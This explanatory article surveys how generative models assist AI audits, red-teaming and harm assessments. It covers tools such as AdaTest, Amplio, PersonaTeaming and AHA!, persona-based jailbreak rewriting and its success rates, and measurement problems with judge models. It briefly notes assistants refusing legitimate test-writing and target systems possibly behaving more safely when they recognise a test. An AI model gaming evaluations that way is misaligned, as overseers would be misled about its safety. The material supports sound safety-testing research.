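# Using Generative AI to Assist Audits, Red-Teaming and Impact Assessments of AI Systems: Benefits and Documented Risks

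## What does it mean to use generative AI to help people test AI systems?

People test AI systems to find out how they fail, mislead or hurt someone, preferably before the public starts using them. Many testers now use generative AI to help, meaning models that produce text or images on request. A model can suggest awkward questions to ask a chatbot, or go through hundreds of the chatbot's answers and mark the ones that look wrong. The human tester stays in charge of the test and is responsible for its result.

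An auditor is the person who examines an AI system, whether in a formal audit or by informally trying to break a chatbot. The target system is the AI system being examined, and the assistant model is the generative model that helps the auditor. The target and the assistant can be built on closely related models. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental auditing system in which both ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

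### Audits, red-teaming and impact assessments

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against stated claims, expectations or standards. The auditor then concludes that the system meets them or identifies how it falls short. *Opening AI's Black Box* (Penn Engineering, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa and colleagues audited chatbots' answers about abortion law in the United States. They compiled each state's law, collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions people might ask, and scored the answers against the law. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota. Accuracy was much lower in the states with greater restrictions.

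Audits like this one usually work from the outside, without the company's cooperation. Some writers would define "audit" more strictly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, requires a third party with deep access to non-public information. It also distinguishes verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties, though an audit can combine the two. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers to call a product team's examination of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance", because a conflict of interest can compromise the information. Diakopoulos also holds that an audit produces only information, which somebody else has to act on.

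Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy; the US National Security Agency took up the idea for computer security in the 1980s. An AI red team reports the failures it finds, each with the input that caused it. These reports show that the failures can happen, but not how often ordinary users would encounter them.

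Park and colleagues treat red-teaming as one form of auditing, and the two do overlap, since a red team that works through a company's written policy is more or less auditing against it. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red-teaming for narrowing to a search for flaws in models. Traditional red teams also questioned plans and assumptions, and they want AI red teams to start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

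An impact assessment is a structured attempt to identify whom an AI system may benefit or harm, how badly, and what could be done about it. In its guidance, ISO/IEC 42005, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes the aim as understanding how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society at large. The result is a list of harms and measures against them. ISO recommends assessing from the design stage onward, so a team may have no working system to test yet and has to reason about effects that nobody has observed.

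### The four jobs of an assistant model

Suppose a company that sells electronics, kitchenware and food supplements online has built a chatbot to recommend products and wants to test it before release. The company has written down its requirements. The chatbot should stay within a customer's budget, avoid inventing specifications or making medical claims, and give the same advice to customers who differ only in traits such as age or ethnicity. One employee has a week to test the chatbot with the help of an assistant model.

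The assistant's first possible job is to propose things to test or worry about. The auditor gives it the list of expectations, a product and a type of customer, and it returns candidate test prompts to send to the target system to see whether that system fails. Park and colleagues built a component called the Scenario Generator to do this. One of its proposals would suit the company well. In it, a customer whose mother cannot afford her medication asks which supplements could manage her blood sugar instead. The auditor can send that message, reword it or discard it. For an impact assessment, the assistant might propose possible harms instead of prompts, such as an elderly customer mistaking the chatbot for a pharmacist, or the chatbot never recommending a small supplier's goods.

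Once the chatbot has answered, a model called a judge model can decide whether each answer shows a failure. The company's chatbot might give four sensible sentences about diet and then claim in the fifth that a herbal capsule lowers blood pressure, which a tired reader could miss. Park and colleagues' judge, the Detector, identifies the turn in the conversation that contains the problem, the type of failure and the level of risk. The auditor then confirms or dismisses the finding. Some findings are false alarms, meaning that the judge has flagged something that is not a failure, such as a polite refusal that mentions blood pressure.

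By midweek the auditor has 300 conversations, too many to remember, so the assistant summarises the evidence. It groups the conversations by product, by type of failure and by the tactic the auditor used. This may show, for example, that nearly all the invented specifications concern chargers. The danger is that people will rely on the summary instead of reading the conversations. In Park and colleagues' system, a component called the Synthesizer does the grouping, and the reader can open each group to see the original exchanges, including attempts that did not produce a failure. Readers need those attempts to judge how often failures occur, since nine failures with chargers in ten attempts is a much higher rate than nine in two hundred.

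The last job is drafting the report. For each finding, the assistant records the test prompt, the chatbot's answer, the expectation it violated and what the chatbot should have done. For an impact assessment, it can draft the list of harms and suggest a measure against each. Park and colleagues note, in explaining their Report Generator, that some auditors leave out valid findings because writing them up is tedious. A draft may therefore keep such findings in the report as well as save time. The auditor still has to read the draft before signing it.

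Errors in some of these jobs matter more than in others. A dull test prompt wastes a minute. But if the judge model misses the blood-pressure claim and the auditor relies on the model's verdict, nobody looks at that conversation again, and the summary and the report both omit the claim.

### Between unaided work and full automation

Without AI assistance, the company's auditor would write every message, read every answer and write the report. People have done much red-teaming this way, sometimes in large groups. At the hacker conference DEF CON, for example, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several companies in one public event.

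In full automation, one language model writes the attacks, another scores the outputs, and the attacker adjusts its tactics in response, all without an auditor. GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) runs multi-step attacks of this kind. The company could run such a program overnight and get a percentage based on thousands of conversations that no person had read. Park and colleagues object that automated attackers overlook harms specific to a trade and may reproduce the blind spots of the models they test. For example, a model that does not recognise a dangerous supplement claim is unlikely to write a prompt that tests for one.

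Using generative AI to help an auditor falls between these two arrangements, and the model's role usually varies by activity within an audit. Park and colleagues assign each activity one of three levels. An activity is "automated" if the model does it without anyone reviewing each output, "augmented" if the model proposes and a person decides, and "reserved" if the person works without the model. In their system, grouping evidence is automated, while proposing, flagging and drafting are augmented. Reading the target system's answers and choosing the next move are reserved for the auditor. The practitioners responsible for the target system review the grouped results of many audits and decide which findings matter. Park and colleagues present this as one reasonable allocation among several.

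### Why people want the help, and what worries them

The most obvious reason to use generative AI in testing is the number of possible inputs. Customers can type anything, in any order, over as many turns as they like, and a fixed team of auditors cannot test all the possibilities.

Trained auditors are also scarce, and most organisations that adopt generative AI lack the people, expertise and time for rigorous red-teaming. Meanwhile, demand for auditors is rising. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

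Red-teaming can also cause psychological harm, because red-teamers read abusive or dangerous content and sometimes have to invent it. A model can take over some of that work.

The first drawback is that the model's judgement is unreliable. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on who asked and what they will do with it, and a transcript may not show either.

Another worry is homogenisation, in which a group's findings become less varied even if each person finds more. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees, could cause this. A few of the 71 auditors who tried Park and colleagues' system noticed anchoring in themselves.

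Over-reliance means accepting a model's output with less checking than its error rate calls for. An auditor who submits the assistant's draft without reading it is over-relying on it, even if the draft is correct.

### Attack success rate

Red-teaming studies mostly report their results as an attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts that produced a failure, as judged by a human or a model. If the company's auditor sends 200 test prompts and counts 12 failures, the rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

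A colleague then reviews the same 200 answers. In five of the twelve that the auditor counted as failures, the chatbot had assured a customer that a certain charger would power a certain laptop, with no product data to support the claim. The charger does work, but the auditor had followed Park and colleagues, who list unwarranted certainty as a type of failure. The colleague removes the five because they think a customer with a working charger has nothing to complain about. The failure rate drops to 7 ÷ 200, or 3.5%, even though the chatbot has not changed.

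Published red-teaming studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, while only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated judges from that literature on the same outputs. Among 520 responses from Llama 3, an older Meta model, the number labelled as successful attacks ranged from 10 (1.9%) to 40 (7.7%), depending on the judge. One of the researchers, labelling by hand under a written guideline, counted 26.

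Some of the spread was plain error. One judge, for example, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. But judges also define harm differently. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and noted that it was false. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, while a human reader may well consider the response harmless. The eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3, but those 112 included 39 of the 48 successful attacks that the human labeller had found.

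The number of tries also changes the recorded failure rate. Suppose a test prompt makes the chatbot fail once in a hundred times. Sending it once gives a 1% chance of recording a failure. Sending it *K* times and recording a failure if any answer fails raises the chance to 1 − 0.99<sup>*K*</sup>, which is about 98% for *K* = 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published study that gave one attack method 392 responses per request in which to succeed and its rival only one, then concluded that the first method was more effective.

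Even with equal tries and an agreed definition, a judge can create a difference between two systems that fail equally often. Let α be the true failure rate, *t* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate is then

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each system's outputs. In 100 outputs from the first system, the judge catches 38 of the 50 failures and adds 8 false alarms, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the second system, it catches 45 failures and adds 15 false alarms, so the measured rate is 60%. A company choosing between two chatbots on these figures would prefer the first, even though both fail equally often. It couldn't detect the problem from the judge's overall accuracy,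 which is the same for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want studies to report a judge's errors separately for each target system.

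## How does a model help people write tests for another AI system?

An auditor can ask an assistant model for fifty test prompts. The model writes them in seconds, but it has no information about where the target system is weak or which failures the auditor cares about, so many will probably be useless. Researchers have therefore built tools that let the auditor steer the model, for example by picking the best suggestions, asking for a particular kind of test or describing the sort of person who might send the message.

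### AdaTest

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, presented AdaTest, a tool that uses the auditor's choices to improve the next batch of tests. (NLP, natural language processing, covers programs that handle text.)

A test in AdaTest is an input together with an expectation about the output. Suppose the target is a sentiment classifier, a program that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral. One test is the sentence "I am a racial minority", with the expectation that the label will not be negative. Each test also has a failure score, which in this case is the probability that the classifier assigns to "negative". The auditor keeps the tests in folders by topic. One round goes like this:

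1. The auditor opens a topic that contains a few tests. The target may pass all of them.
2. AdaTest picks seven tests and puts them into a prompt for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Tests with high failure scores tend to go last, where they influence GPT-3 most.
3. GPT-3 writes new tests in the same vein, typically between 25 and 150.
4. AdaTest runs all of them on the target and sorts them by failure score.
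5. The auditor reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and files them, perhaps in a new subtopic.
6. The tests that the auditor kept can serve as examples in the next round.

The fifth step needs a person because a high score only means that the target violated the expectation, and the expectation may be wrong. GPT-3 proposed "I'm tired of being silenced" as a sentence that the classifier should not call negative, but it plainly is negative. If the auditor kept it, GPT-3 would write more complaints that the classifier correctly labels as negative.

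Over several rounds, the tests get closer to inputs that the target system gets wrong. One person in Ribeiro and Lundberg's study began with "This is not good", which the classifier gave no chance of being positive. It gave a later suggestion about pizza a 28% chance and one about Thai escargot a 60% chance. It rated "I didn't think the eggs were very good" as positive with 94% confidence.

Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. The lower figure comes from an experiment in which ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and the auto-complete of GPT-2, an older language model. They worked in eight-minute sessions, using AdaTest in half of the sessions and CheckList, a tool in which the tester writes sentence templates, in the other half. They found about five times as many failures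 per minute with AdaTest. Someone found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

The tenfold figure comes from a study of 24 Americans without technical training, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a program for moderating comments, would score as toxic. The study compared AdaTest with an improved version of Dynabench, in which people write tests by hand and see the target's output as they type. Everyone spent five minutes on the manual tool and then ten on AdaTest, so some of the gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

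AdaTest was tried on eight tasks, but the controlled comparisons cover only sentiment, auto-complete and toxicity. Some of the other evidence is anecdotal. A bilingual speaker with no technical background found 32 gender errors in English-to-Portuguese translations with AdaTest and four without it. At a large software company, a team had already tested its program for spotting tasks in emails and had used GPT-3 to write extra data to fix the bugs. Two members then spent an hour with AdaTest and found many more bugs, including some the team thought it had fixed. Since the team had already used the same language model, the improvement probably came from AdaTest's loop.

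The size of the gain is specific to 2022, when AdaTest was compared with people writing every test by hand, which is slow. An auditor today would more likely compare it with directly asking a much stronger model for tests. The systems tested were also mostly programs that choose from a few possible labels, which makes a failure score easy to calculate. The shopping chatbot from the earlier example writes whole paragraphs, and there is no ready-made measure of how close it came to giving medical advice, so a judge model would have to supply the score. The judge's mistakes would then misdirect the search, because harmless answers that it wrongly flagged would rise to the top of the auditor's list.

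### AdaTest++ and the testing of hunches

Auditors steered AdaTest mainly by giving it examples, so someone who wanted sarcastic film reviews had to write a few first. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, an extended version in which the auditor can also type a request, such as "Write sentences about friendship". AdaTest++ keeps a tree of topics in view, with the number of passed and failed tests in each, and lets the auditor label a result "Not sure".

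To find out what auditors might want to request, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers test a sentiment classifier. Each had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. Some started from known weaknesses of language models, such as difficulty with negation. They also formed hypotheses from the failures they saw. One researcher noticed that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that a cheerful first half outweighs a sad second half. A model can immediately write twenty more sentences with the same structure, which makes that guess easy to check.

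Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five request templates. With one, an auditor asks the model for a test in a given style on a given subject, such as a news item about female priests. With another, the auditor provides a sentence with a gap and describes what should fill it. With a third, the auditor asks for a list of the kinds of test a field might need, which helps when they have run out of ideas.

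Six practitioners from a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier for bias about identity, and three tested a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3. GPT-3 also wrote the suggestions, so the second group was using the model to find its own failures.

| Average per person | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
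| Failed tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passed tests saved | 24 | 21.3 |
| "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Share of failures from model-written tests | 80% | 64% |

Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues found 0.83 failures a minute overall. Earlier users of AdaTest had found between 0.6 and 2 a minute, so the additions did not clearly make people faster. However, the earlier users had an easier task, with a set topic and some tests to start from. The study had no comparison group, so it is more useful for what it shows about how people work with such a tool.

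The six practitioners covered 26 different topics, with hardly any overlap. The sentiment classifier rated "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive and the same sentence with "poor" as negative. The bot's answers included made-up restaurants in Seattle and a claim that there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round. People's first ideas often came from their own lives; one participant had a child's mathematics textbook nearby and began with sums. Later, the suggestions gave them ideas. One participant who was looking for something else noticed that the bot sometimes repeated the question as its answer, and created a new folder for that.

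Participants also showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. One suspected that the sentiment classifier was biased against Mormons and asked for sentences that showed bias against them, but never for neutral sentences about them. Two others thought that the bot was bad at arithmetic and did not save the sums it got right. An auditor can't use such records to calculate how often the target fails or to find out that the suspicion was wrong. An assistant model could make this worse, since it will write as many one-sided tests as the auditor requests. Auditors can counter this by requesting the opposite case as well. If the shopping company's auditor suspects that the chatbot talks down to older customers, the assistant should write each message twice, changing only the customer's age.

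The "Not sure" label also helped reveal gaps in the developers' requirements. For example, the sentiment classifier rated "She is an illegal immigrant" as negative, and participants could not decide whether that was a failure because nobody had specified how the classifier should treat such sentences.

### Finding the areas that nobody has tested

An auditor who follows up failures and hunches can spend a week on one narrow part of the target's behaviour. One way to avoid this is to decide what the tests should cover before writing them. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), short for AI-Assisted Red-Teaming, describes a method from Google that starts with dimensions such as the type of harm, the format of the request and the region. A language model lists possible values for each dimension, people remove the irrelevant ones and set the proportions, and the model then writes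 prompts that combine them. The shopping company might combine its list of forbidden claims with its products and types of customer.

In a demonstration that generated 3,269 prompts, Radharapu and colleagues examined a sample of 120 and judged 92.5% of that sample good enough for testing. But coverage was uneven: five places, including Mexico and Micronesia, accounted for 53.4% of the regions mentioned. How-to guides made up 5% of the prompts, while thirteen other formats appeared once each. The team deliberately skipped the step in which people edit the lists, so the results fairly reflect what the model produces without human correction.

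*Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes Amplio, a tool built at Apple for expanding an existing set of test prompts. Amplio displays the prompts as dots on a map, with similar ones close together, so that thinly covered subjects appear as gaps. To fill a gap, the auditor picks a prompt and creates variations of it by adding or removing a concept such as "surveillance", drawing an arrow to another prompt to generate mixtures of the two, or giving a language model an instruction in plain words.

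Eighteen professional red-teamers at Apple used Amplio on a sample of 1,000 prompts. Each spent about 24 minutes, and together they added 1,218 new prompts. Fourteen of the 18 ranked the plain instruction as the most useful method. Mixing prompts was less reliable and sometimes put two unrelated questions side by side. Although one participant asked for it, Amplio did not run the new prompts on a target system, so the study shows that people can fill gaps quickly but not that the gaps contained failures. Some regions of the map may be empty because no real user would write such prompts.

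Vipera applies a similar idea to image generators. If an auditor generates pictures of a doctor, for example, Vipera draws a tree of what they contain, such as a doctor and nurse in the foreground and an office in the background. If the auditor adds "gender" under "doctor", a model labels the doctor's gender in every picture and a bar chart shows the results. An assistant model also suggests other things to compare, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope, and new prompts, such as the same scene with a nurse.

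*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) tested its tool with 20 students and four expert auditors, who used each of three versions for 15 minutes. With the model's suggestions, people tried more prompts and more criteria but saved fewer findings per prompt, about 0.8 bookmarked charts or images with the full tool against 1.2 with the plainest version. The suggestions may have kept people exploring when they should have been looking closely. But everyone started with the plainest version and finished with the full one, so they may have had less left to discover by the end.

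Five participants thought the suggestions became repetitive or less useful over time. Many noticed mistakes in the labels, but only about half tried to correct them. In the full version, the model wrote 78% of the criteria but only 51% of the prompts, which suggests that participants wanted more control over what they sent to the target.

### PersonaTeaming

An AI system can answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses this to vary tests. A language model takes a seed prompt, which is an existing request that the target should refuse, and rewrites it from the viewpoint of a persona, a short description of an imaginary person. For example, with a political strategist as the persona, a request for a sexist argument becomes a question about campaign material.

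Deng and colleagues wrote four personas themselves. The strategist and a historian who challenges accepted accounts of the past represent expert red-teamers, and a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor represent ordinary users. The program can also generate a new persona for each seed prompt. A judge model scores how suitable the new persona is for rewriting that prompt, from 0 to 1, based on the persona's background, behaviour and skills, and on whether it offers an unusual angle. The judge scores the current persona in the same way. The new persona replaces the current one if it scores at least as high, and letting it win ties keeps the program from using the same persona for ever. The fitness score is only a prediction, because the target has not yet seen the rewritten prompt.

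The experiment used up to 150 seed prompts and six target models, all of them now some way behind the best. The comparison was with RainbowPlus, an automated program that rewrites prompts by type of harm and style of attack but has no personas. Deng and colleagues added personas to it and measured the attack success rate:

| Target | No persona | Historian | Invented expert personas |
|---|---|---|---|
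| GPT-4o | 11% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10% | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 31% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 22% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| Average | 15.3% | 25.7% | 22.3% |

The historian raised the average rate by 68%, but the wording varied less because every prompt came from the same character. Invented experts raised the rate by 46% and made the wording vary slightly more than with no persona. The mother and the yoga instructor lowered the average a little, to 14.3% and 13.3%. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives make attacks succeed and that everyday circumstances make them varied. An auditor who tests a shop's chatbot might still prefer the yoga instructor to the historian, because she resembles a customer.

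In this experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, scored the personas, and was also one of the targets. A judge model decided whether each answer was unsafe, and GPT-4o is the only judge that Deng and colleagues name.

GPT-4o may therefore write prompts that work especially well on itself and closely related models. The figures are partly consistent with this. With the historian, the success rate rose by 17 percentage points on GPT-4o and 14 on GPT-4o-mini, but by only three on each of Google's Gemini models. However, it also rose by 12 and 13 points on Alibaba's two Qwen models, so an advantage against OpenAI's models cannot fully explain the increases.

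If GPT-4o also judged the answers, it might rate its own bad answers as safe for the same reason it gave them, which would make it look safer than the other targets. It might also mark an answer as unsafe because the persona's prompt sounds sinister, which would exaggerate the benefit of personas on every target. Comparing the same target with and without a persona removes any constant error, but personas change the style of the prompts and answers, which may change the judge's error rate. To settle this, people would have to label a sample of answers from each target, with and without personas. The experiment is decent evidence that expert personas uncover more failures in some models, but only weak evidence of how many more.

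Deng and colleagues then built an interface in which people write their own personas, edit the resulting prompts and ask for suggestions. Eleven people who evaluate or red-team generative AI professionally tried it. They spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using a tool based on categories of harm and attack, and thirty using the persona interface.

All but one participant wrote a persona about themselves, usually including their hobbies or profession. They were more reluctant to have this persona ask for something harmful than to have an invented character do it. One participant said that writing as "I" felt too close. Using invented characters could therefore spare red-teamers some discomfort, but it might make the tests less lifelike.

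The rewritten prompts surprised all the participants, and all of them edited the prompts further. Participants who made more edits had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that refining prompts is a better use of time than writing more personas. That may be right, but each edit is also another attempt, and more attempts tend to produce more successes even if the edits don't improve the prompt. The sessions also ran in a fixed order, so participants had already practised for twenty minutes before they reached the personas. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for a larger experiment that varies the order.

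Participants often used the suggestions to come up with their own ideas instead of following them. One compared the process to brainstorming ideas for cocktails. Another saw a suggestion about a persona's technical skill and instead wrote about a researcher with an urgent deadline, which worked. Even a poor suggestion can help in this way if it makes the auditor think of something else.

### When the assistant refuses

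Developers usually train models to decline harmful requests, and a request for a test prompt can look exactly like one. Six of the 18 red-teamers who used Amplio ran into such refusals. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards hold up over long conversations, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

Refusals can also be rare. *PentestEval* (2025), which measures how well language models find and exploit weaknesses in software, counted six refusals in 648 attempts to write or revise an exploit, or 0.9%. The models, the wording and the field all differ from those in *ADVERSA*, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which difference matters most. To learn how often its own assistant refuses, an audit team has to test it on the subject of the audit.

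Refusals probably do the most damage on the topics where testing matters most. The shopping company's assistant might write a hundred messages about chargers but refuse to write one from a customer who wants to replace prescribed medicine with supplements. If the auditor accepts whatever comes back, the test set will look large but leave out the worst cases. The auditor can write the missing messages by hand or use a model without these restrictions. *ADVERSA* took the second approach and trained its own attacker on more than 10,000 examples, which would be a lot of work for one employee with a week to test a chatbot. Those examples were also single messages, although the attacker then had to keep up conversations of up to ten rounds.

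### When the tests are unrealistic

Models also write tests that no real person would send. One of AART's combinations is advice on robbing tourists, written as a press release. When an Apple red-teamer used Amplio to add the concept of surveillance to a question about spying on a partner, the result was a question about watching people's "phones and knees".

Models also make less obvious errors in how they imitate the way people talk. One practitioner in the PersonaTeaming study observed that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. People make this mistake too. In the AdaTest study, progressives and conservatives wrote statements for their own side and for the other side. Ribeiro and Lundberg then asked other participants from each side whether they could imagine posting the statements written for their side. These participants accepted statements written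 by the opposing side only half as often as those written by their own. An auditor who doesn't belong to a group is therefore poorly placed to notice when a model imitates it badly.

One response is to base tests on real incidents. Three of the PersonaTeaming practitioners wanted the tool to draw on incidents their own teams had collected. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for safety, security and privacy, bases its safety prompts partly on published reports of AI incidents. Its instructions limit the model to one to three sentences without role-play, on the grounds that real users type short requests.

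Artificial tests waste time and could also mislead. If the target system recognises a contrived scenario as a test, it may behave more carefully than it would with a customer, and a low attack success rate would then overstate its safety. The PersonaTeaming experiment recorded only whether the target failed, so its rates cannot show whether this happened. The shopping company could check for it once it has real customer messages. The assistant would rewrite each message in its own words, keeping the same request, and the auditor would send both versions to the chatbot. If the chatbot fails more often on the customers' wording, the generated tests are making it look safer than it is.

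## How do tools generate possible harms and incident cases?

An impact assessment often starts before there is a system to test, so the team works from a description of the planned system. An assistant model can help by inventing incident cases (accounts of an AI system causing or nearly causing harm) or by finding real ones in a database. Real and invented cases can look alike, but a reader can check only the real ones against a source.

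### AHA!'s grid

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe a tool whose name is short for Anticipating Harms of AI. One of their examples is a technology company that wants AI to decide which job applicants are qualified. AHA! gets from that description to a list of harms in four steps:

1. Someone lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system could affect. The researchers wrote the hiring list themselves. It includes the applicant, future applicants, the hiring manager, the system's developers and the applicant's family. GPT-3 then followed that example to write lists for four other scenarios, which the researchers refined.
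2. The user chooses ways in which the system could go wrong. It could accept an unqualified person or reject a qualified one, and it could do so once or repeatedly. The error could be egregious or of unspecified severity. The user can also name a harm to look for, such as financial strain, or leave that open. These four choices give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 behaviours.
3. Each pair of a stakeholder and a behaviour is a cell in a grid, and AHA! writes a short case for each cell. In one case, the reader is an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified. The case breaks off at "you may be harmed because".
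4. GPT-3 and crowd workers, who are people paid online for small tasks, complete the sentence.

Small changes to a case's wording affected the answers. Crowd workers engaged more deeply when the case addressed them as "you". The case also had to state what would happen after the system's decision. When a case about software that detects toxic emails left this out, both people and GPT-3 described ways to misuse the software, so the researchers specified that the software would notify the employee's manager.

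The five scenarios produced 4,113 examples, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. Crowd workers had written 63% of the meaningless ones, even though the researchers had already rejected about 40% of crowd responses and asked for replacements. So by 2022, GPT-3 was at least as good as crowd workers at finishing such a sentence sensibly.

The two sources tended to produce different harms. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, damage to well-being and lost opportunities such as jobs or loans, and the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotypes. In the hiring scenario, this difference was small enough to be chance. Buçinca and colleagues also counted how many distinct kinds of harm each source found per stakeholder:

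| Scenario | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating social media | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Deciding on loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

They conclude that combining people and a model gives a more comprehensive list. That may be true, but the comparison favours the combination. Three people and three runs of GPT-3 completed each case, so the last column draws on twice as many answers as each of the others and could never be lower than either. Six runs of GPT-3 might also have found more kinds of harm than three, so a fair test would use the same number of answers for people, GPT-3 and the combination.

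Only some of the distinctions in the grid affected the harms generated. Wrongly accusing someone of toxic language led to different harms from missing real abuse, and naming a harm produced more examples of it. Whether an error was repeated or egregious made no detectable difference to the kinds of harm, so an auditor could probably drop those two distinctions and read a quarter as many cases. But the researchers suspect that their wording was too subtle, so stronger wording might make the distinctions useful.

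### From inventing harms to reviewing them

Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine responsible AI experts, seven from a large technology company and two from universities. Each brainstormed harms for a scenario and then looked through AHA!'s examples. All nine found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten that a content moderation system also affects the human moderators. These results are encouraging, but anyone who reads hundreds of examples is likely to find something new. The interviews also could not measure how much the additions would improve a finished assessment.

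The number of examples was a problem. One participant expected the main work to be filtering them for harms that a team could act on, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that AHA! may replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. Another participant imagined getting a bigger legal budget by telling an executive that the system had 700 legal issues. That number would mean very little, because anyone can double it by requesting twice as many completions.

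Participants disagreed about when to use the tool. Some wanted to give the examples to untrained teams as a starting point, while others feared that teams would copy them into the assessment without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues recommend brainstorming first and using AHA! mainly as a second check.

### Rights, severity and legal risk

A long list would be easier to review if the model could also sort it by importance. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) tried this in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* with AFRIA, a tool for the fundamental rights impact assessments that the European Union's AI Act requires before some high-risk systems go into use. They rebuilt AHA!'s grid without the crowd workers and ran the same five scenarios. They used GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI had withdrawn the older GPT-3 model.

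The reported share of cells with meaningful harms is 93.7%, close to AHA!'s 93%, but it excludes the 9.1% of cells in which the invented case made no sense. When those are included, about 85% of the 2,189 cells contained a meaningful harm.

AFRIA did much worse at naming the rights at stake. Only 58.2% of its answers on this task were meaningful, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded the nonsensical cases. One GPT-3.5-turbo answer was that a hiring system might violate the hiring manager's right to non-discrimination, although the candidates were the ones facing discrimination. The model also mislabelled the right to health as the right to life. The researchers counted such labels as errors because a small organisation may have no lawyer to correct them.

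The severity and likelihood ratings did not help set priorities because GPT-3.5-turbo rated almost every harm high on both. Attempts to have a model sort the harms into categories also failed, so Zhang and colleagues sorted 4,580 of them by hand. The suggested remedies mostly made sense, although they were reviewed only preliminarily.

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-4 to list possible uses of a technology in 46 fields, such as education. For each use, GPT-4 specifies the purpose, the capability involved, who runs the system and whom it affects. The tool discards uses that GPT-4 rates as unrealistic. GPT-4 then receives the text of the AI Act, labels each remaining use as prohibited, high risk, or limited or low risk, and gives reasons. Herdel and colleagues report that 94.5% of these labels were correct.

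Herdel and colleagues tested only one technology, facial recognition and analysis, for which GPT-4 proposed 138 uses. It labelled 10 as prohibited, 66 as high risk and 62 as limited or low risk. Three compliance experts rated each use, and the label that at least two of them chose counted as correct. But the experts saw GPT-4's label and justification before deciding whether to agree. They agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Herdel and colleagues suggest that some experts may have defaulted to GPT-4's label.

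Nine of the 13 experts came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, where the researchers selected people whose legal jobs probably involved AI systems. As an attention check, the researchers planted a prohibited use with a low-risk label and a false justification. Participants had to pass only two of three checks, so someone could accept the planted label and still count as an expert. The share of participants who rejected that label would be better evidence about the labels than the 94.5%, which mainly measures how often people agreed with GPT-4.

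People can also reasonably disagree about how the law applies. GPT-4 rated the use of facial recognition to find suspects in video footage as high risk rather than prohibited, because the Act bans only real-time identification. Two experts wanted to prohibit it, and the third thought it was low risk.

### Farsight

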